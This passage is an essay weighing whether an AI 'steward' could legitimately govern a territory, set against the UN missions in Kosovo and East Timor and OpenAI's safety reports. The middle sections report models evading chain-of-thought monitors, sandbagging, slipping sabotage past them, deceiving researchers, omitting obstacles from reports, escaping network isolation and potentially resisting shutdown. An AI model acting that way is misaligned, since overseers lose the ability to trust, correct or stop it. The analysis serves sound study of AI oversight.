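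The Security Council is unlikely to vote to put an AI system in charge of a territory. Chesterman sees no political appetite even for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. More likely, human administrators will delegate more and more decisions to AI systems whose work they cannot check. Rost expects the problems he describes to become pressing with advisory systems, well before any superintelligence exists.

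### A six-part test of authority

Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can demand reasons from a minister because they could follow her explanation. He calls this similarity cognitive comparability and asks what happens to the usual checks on power without it.

Five of the six parts of his test come from political theory and the study of institutions. The sixth, corrigibility, comes from AI safety research and means that people can correct a system or shut it down. A proposal has to pass all six. He tries each part on one existing institution, then applies the whole test to an imagined superintelligence with authority over one defined field, such as checking compliance with treaties. In this scenario, human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the arrangement, and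 must renew it periodically. He also assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate.

As written, this mandate is much safer than Kouchner's, which covered nearly everything and had no expiry date. The last column of the table applies the same questions to UNMIK, which Rost does not discuss.

| Question | Existing institution | Imagined superintelligence | UNMIK |
|---|---|---|---|
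| Legitimacy: can citizens assess the reasons for decisions? | a sentencing tool used in American courts | fails; needs new theory | they could have, when UNMIK gave reasons |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face sanctions? | central banks | weak; technical progress might help | to New York, hardly at all to residents |
| Corrigibility: can people correct or stop it? | Roman dictators | unsolved | the Secretary-General could replace the administrator, but a veto protects the mission |
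| Non-domination: can the governed contest its decisions? | the European Commission | fails; needs new theory | rarely |
| Subsidiarity: does it hold only the powers needed at its level? | the European Union's warning procedure for national parliaments | fails; better design might help | no, it kept even the railways |
| Resilience: can the rest of the system cope if it fails? | financial regulation after 2008 | fails; better design might help | partly, since KFOR and other bodies were separate |

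Non-domination is an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On his account, people are unfree if someone could interfere arbitrarily in their lives, even if that person never does. Even a kind superintelligence would therefore dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Rost thinks redesigning institutions cannot remove this problem, because it comes from the gap in ability between the superintelligence and the people it governs.

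He also argues that the checks on a superintelligence would all weaken together if overseers could not judge its performance for themselves, because each check depends on that judgment. A central bank that explains itself badly, by contrast, still has to face a legislature and a government that appoints its leaders.

Kosovo's checks also failed together, even without a gap in intelligence, because one office controlled them all. The administrator appointed the judges, chose the commissioners who reviewed his detentions, and decided which documents the complaints panel could obtain. Rost may be right about superintelligence, but an AI steward with the administrator's powers over its own overseers would escape their checks even if people understood every step of its reasoning.

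His result is partly built into his definitions. A system whose reasoning exceeds human understanding is bound to fail a test of whether citizens can assess its reasons. He replies that the test is not rigged, because it gives mixed results for existing institutions. That reply is fairly weak, because he applies only one of the six questions to each of those institutions. He concedes that real institutions do not pass all six perfectly. UNMIK, a human government, does badly on most of them. A more useful question is whether a steward would do worse than the human alternative.

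Rost also acknowledges that it matters why people cannot follow a system's reasoning. Engineers may solve the problem if people only lack the tools to read it, but not if no human mind could follow it even with full access. He expects the latter in his imagined case, but people judge many government decisions by evidence and results without knowing how the official reached them. He considers judging by results the most promising basis for an AI's authority, but warns that a very capable system could influence the measures people use to judge it. The UN did something similar in Kosovo, without superior ability, when it assessed progress on work that it partly controlled.

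### Whether present systems keep within their authority

Developers now measure whether an AI system stays within its permissions and whether people can tell what it is doing, both of which would matter if it governed. None of the evidence here concerns governing, and most of it comes from OpenAI, an American AI company, reporting on its own models in programming and office work.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports encouraging results on permissions. Astra respected security boundaries and stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

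But Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Models of this kind write out working notes, called a chain of thought, which monitors read for signs of trouble. Astra had more control over its notes and was less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI stresses that in most of these tests people had told the model to hide. On 9 September the company added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a model is not shown to be reliable in every setting just because no failures have been observed.

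Forkast, a news site, reports that the AI model Astra's actions, taken alone, were easier to monitor than its predecessor's. That would help in overseeing an AI steward, because a government acts through orders, payments and laws that others can inspect. Forkast also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort.

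Later models do not show steady improvement:

- **GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI cancelled its planned October launch. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it had acted beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named it as an example of a model held back for more safety work.
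- **GPT-6.1 Terra.** Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that this cheaper model, released in October, was likelier than its predecessor to stay within scope and to admit its limitations.
- **GPT-6.2 Astra.** According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentator's review that quotes OpenAI's safety document of November, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it showed more signs of recognising tests, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of them, and more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

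Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI is investigating why the omissions occur. For a steward, these omissions are probably the most relevant defect. The Security Council learned about its governments in Kosovo and East Timor largely from the UN's own reports, and a government that leaves its difficulties out of such reports is hard to supervise even if it never exceeds its powers.

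Isolating a model has also failed to contain it. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a model in training got round OpenAI's network barriers and gained limited internet access, and that the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI says it depends heavily on isolation during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, a model's tendency to act as its developers intend, to prevent harm. As models gain wider access, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the system. An AI steward would need access to registries, bank accounts and police communications, so people could not protect themselves by isolating it.

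### Mandate text and dismissal

The wording of the Kosovo mandate restrained the administrator less than it might have, mainly because he interpreted it himself. Before an AI steward took office, lawyers could give it thousands of invented disputes to see how it interpreted its powers, which nobody could have done with Kouchner. These tests would be less useful if the system recognised them and behaved differently.

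Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could probably make the AI systems of that time refuse to violate international agreements, given a few years of serious work. They thought this might be extremely difficult for more capable systems. An outside court should therefore have the final say on the limits of a steward's mandate. Judges could do this even for quite a capable system, because they can decide whether a mandate covers selling a factory without understanding the system's reasons for selling it.

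A court would not stop every expansion of an AI system's mandate. Rost describes legislatures that, after seeing a system perform well, lawfully hand it one field after another until little remains for them to decide. Emergencies and unclear boundaries can also widen a mandate, as Annan's reading of resolution 1244 did.

Dismissal worked for human administrators because they complied. The Secretary-General could replace an administrator, who left for another job while a successor took over the same staff. Administrators had careers and reputations outside the territory, so they had reasons to leave without resisting. Dismissing an AI steward would involve separate steps to stop the system, cancel its access to money and records, and put something in its place.

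Stopping a present-day AI system may be comparatively easy. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a central control that can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds. No Secretary-General could recall an official that fast. The control is in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own off switch. But OpenAI controls both the switch and the computers the models run on. If a company ran a steward for the UN, the contract would have to say who could order the company to stop it, and the residents' elected assembly would have a strong claim to that power.

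An off switch is less reassuring if the system is a superintelligence. Chesterman calls it "a comfort only while machines remain fallible", because a more capable system might predict an attempt to shut it down or manipulate the people who would make it. Rost sees three obvious ways in which a very capable system would submit to shutdown. Its developers might succeed in giving it that value, but that is the alignment problem itself. They might make evasion impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this for a system that capable. Or the system might be unable to evade shutdown, which contradicts the premise that it is very capable. He also leaves open the possibility that the system would conclude it should accept control because government works better when people trust it.

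A less capable AI system would probably be harder to replace than to stop. The UN could change the person in charge of Kosovo, but nobody could have removed the whole administration in 1999 without closing the hospitals. A new model from the same developer might also share the old one's faults. Appointing several new administrators did not solve that problem in Kosovo either, since UNMIK kept its immunity and reserved powers throughout.

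### Consultation

An AI steward could consult people far more thoroughly than the UN did. In East Timor, UNTAET listened mainly to leaders in Dili. An AI could send every resident a draft law in their own language, read every reply and publish an answer to each objection.

Mass consultation by an AI system would improve the information that reached the government, but the East Timorese leaders complained mainly that their advice had no effect. An AI system with the final say, as the UN administrator had, could collect a million opinions and still do as it judged best. Consultation might even make this easier, because the system could cite it as evidence that people had been heard.

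Private conversations with a system also give residents less chance to act together than a council does. The four East Timorese ministers had influence in December 2000 because they could threaten to resign together, in public. Residents who each talk separately to a steward do not learn how many others agree with them, and only the steward has everyone's views. A mandate should therefore keep elected bodies that meet in the open and have a binding vote on at least some matters, with the system's consultations as a supplement.

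### Courts and complaints

Kosovo's international judges depended on the administration for their next contracts, and the administrator could ignore their rulings. An AI administrator, like a human one, needs no power over judges' jobs, and its mandate should deny it that power. A court cannot imprison software, so it would have to address its orders to the people who run the system and be able to enforce those orders against them.

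Chesterman warns against making an AI system a legal person that is liable for its own mistakes, because its makers could then direct claimants to a defendant that owns nothing. He prefers strict duties of oversight for the humans involved, and a requirement that they set money aside for possible harm. The lead-poisoned families in Mitrovica faced a similar problem when their complaint against an organisation with legal immunity brought them no compensation.

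Secrecy would be another obstacle. In a 2016 case that Rost uses to test legitimacy, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a commercial program that estimated the risk of reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The developer treated the program's workings as a trade secret, and the court could not compel disclosure. A steward built by a company could bring the same secrecy into every case against the government. In Kosovo, NATO's rules on intelligence similarly kept information from detainees.

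An AI steward has no career to protect and would not be embarrassed by a public hearing. It could log every complaint, and the evidence behind each decision, from its first day. But vanity was a minor cause of UNMIK's resistance to complaints. UN lawyers weakened the Human Rights Advisory Panel to protect the organisation's immunity and money, and whoever owned or commissioned a steward would have similar interests. Bad publicity would also work only through people who could change the system, because the system itself would have no reputation to worry about.

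AI companies have begun to admit outside examiners. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, training data and staff discussions. California's attorney general had just sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, including one in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The examiners' access is deeper than any UNMIK gave its panel, but OpenAI chose them and agreed the terms with them, much as UNMIK designed its own supervisor. The arrangement could therefore weaken when the findings become damaging to the company.

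Human administrations also had staff who disagreed with them. Chopra's resignation, the district administrators' protest note and leaked reports from two East Timorese districts supplied some of the best evidence about UNTAET. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be among the more effective ways of checking compliance with AI agreements. A steward that replaced most civil servants would leave few potential whistleblowers. This may be the most serious loss on the list, because courts, journalists and complaints bodies all relied on what insiders told them.

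### The end date

An AI steward should have a mandate that lapses without renewal, like East Timor's, and Rost includes regular renewal in the case he tests. Engineers could set the steward's access to bank accounts and registries to expire on the same day as the mandate, so that ending its rule would not depend on its cooperation. OpenAI has suggested a comparable rule for its own research in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue a major training run.

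An expiry date on a mandate is useful only if someone else can take over, as East Timor's ministers could after eight months of running their own departments. A very capable AI steward would make this harder, because every handover would mean worse services for a while, and voters might reasonably refuse it. After twenty years there might be no officials left who remembered how to run the water supply.

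An AI steward would probably cost far less than either UN mission did. That would save taxpayers money, but it would also remove the kind of budget pressure that is now shrinking UNMIK.

### What surrounded the two territories

The UN missions in Kosovo and East Timor governed about 2.6 million people, and the rest of the world was outside their control. Governments paid for both missions, foreign journalists and monitors criticised them, and troops could return when East Timor's security forces fought each other in 2006. The administrators' reasons, such as fear of unrest or a shortage of judges, were also ordinary enough for a reader in another country to weigh and reject.

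If an AI steward governed a territory the size of Kosovo or East Timor, most of these outside checks would remain. A steward with a worldwide mandate, for instance over dangerous technologies, would have no outsiders in the same sense, because every government would be subject to its decisions and many might come to depend on it for information. Rost notes that such a single authority is also a single point of failure. He suggests having several systems check each other but does not work out how. Systems with similar training could also make the same mistakes.

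An AI steward would draw no salary, so it would not distort the local labour market as the UN's salaries did in East Timor, but much of the money would go to a technology company. Chesterman compares such companies' power with that of the East India Company, which had its own army and governed on behalf of others while making a profit. He says the main difficulty of AI governance is that users have an interest in restraining AI but lack the leverage to do it, and the companies that could do it have little interest. The inhabitants of Kosovo were in a similar position under the UN, although the UN was not trying to make money from them.

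### Whether the UN failed through structure or lack of ability

One could argue that the UN's failures came from how states had arranged its power, and that a more able ruler under the same rules would have failed too. Several of the worst cases fit this argument, including two in which officials already had the relevant information. They had the judges' ruling on the detentions after the bus bombing and the blood tests from the camps at Mitrovica.

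Other failures came from a lack of ability, such as the shortages of police and judges, the sale of Kosovo's firms without valuations, and the apparently unnoticed rivalry between East Timor's new army and police. An AI system might well have done better at valuing firms, translating laws and processing claims, though present systems still make mistakes. On OpenAI's benchmark of prompts designed to induce errors, GPT-6.1 Terra erred on 4.3 per cent at its most careful setting and 16.7 per cent at a low one, according to Help Net Security.

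Some problems came from the positions of governments, not from the structure of the missions or the skill of their administrators. Indonesia would not hand over its officers for trial, and the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed about Kosovo's status. A cleverer administrator might have negotiated somewhat better, but could not have made Russia and the United States want the same outcome for Kosovo.

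The claim about structure is only partly true, but this supports the case for an AI steward less than it might seem to. The administrators' weakness was a check on them, because they needed Albanian judges and East Timorese leaders to make their governments work. A steward that could draft every judgment and run every office would not need local people, who would lose the leverage that had substituted for accountability. Greater ability would reduce the failures caused by incapacity but could make the structural ones worse.

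Some abuses, however, grew out of incapacity, and a better-equipped government would have had less reason to commit them. UNMIK defended detention without judges partly by arguing that the courts could not protect secret evidence. If a competent system had helped the courts handle such evidence in 2001, Haekkerup would have had a weaker excuse for these detentions, but he would still have had the power to order them.

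Human administrators could also get much of the benefit by using AI for translation, records and claims while making the decisions themselves. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing more than others does not give anyone the right to command them, so an expert can remain an adviser. But it is hard to ensure that humans actually make the decisions. Kosovo's Interim Administrative Council once endorsed four regulations prepared by UNMIK at a single meeting. An administrator who received four hundred drafts a day from a system that was usually right would soon sign them without reading them, and the system would then be governing without a mandate.
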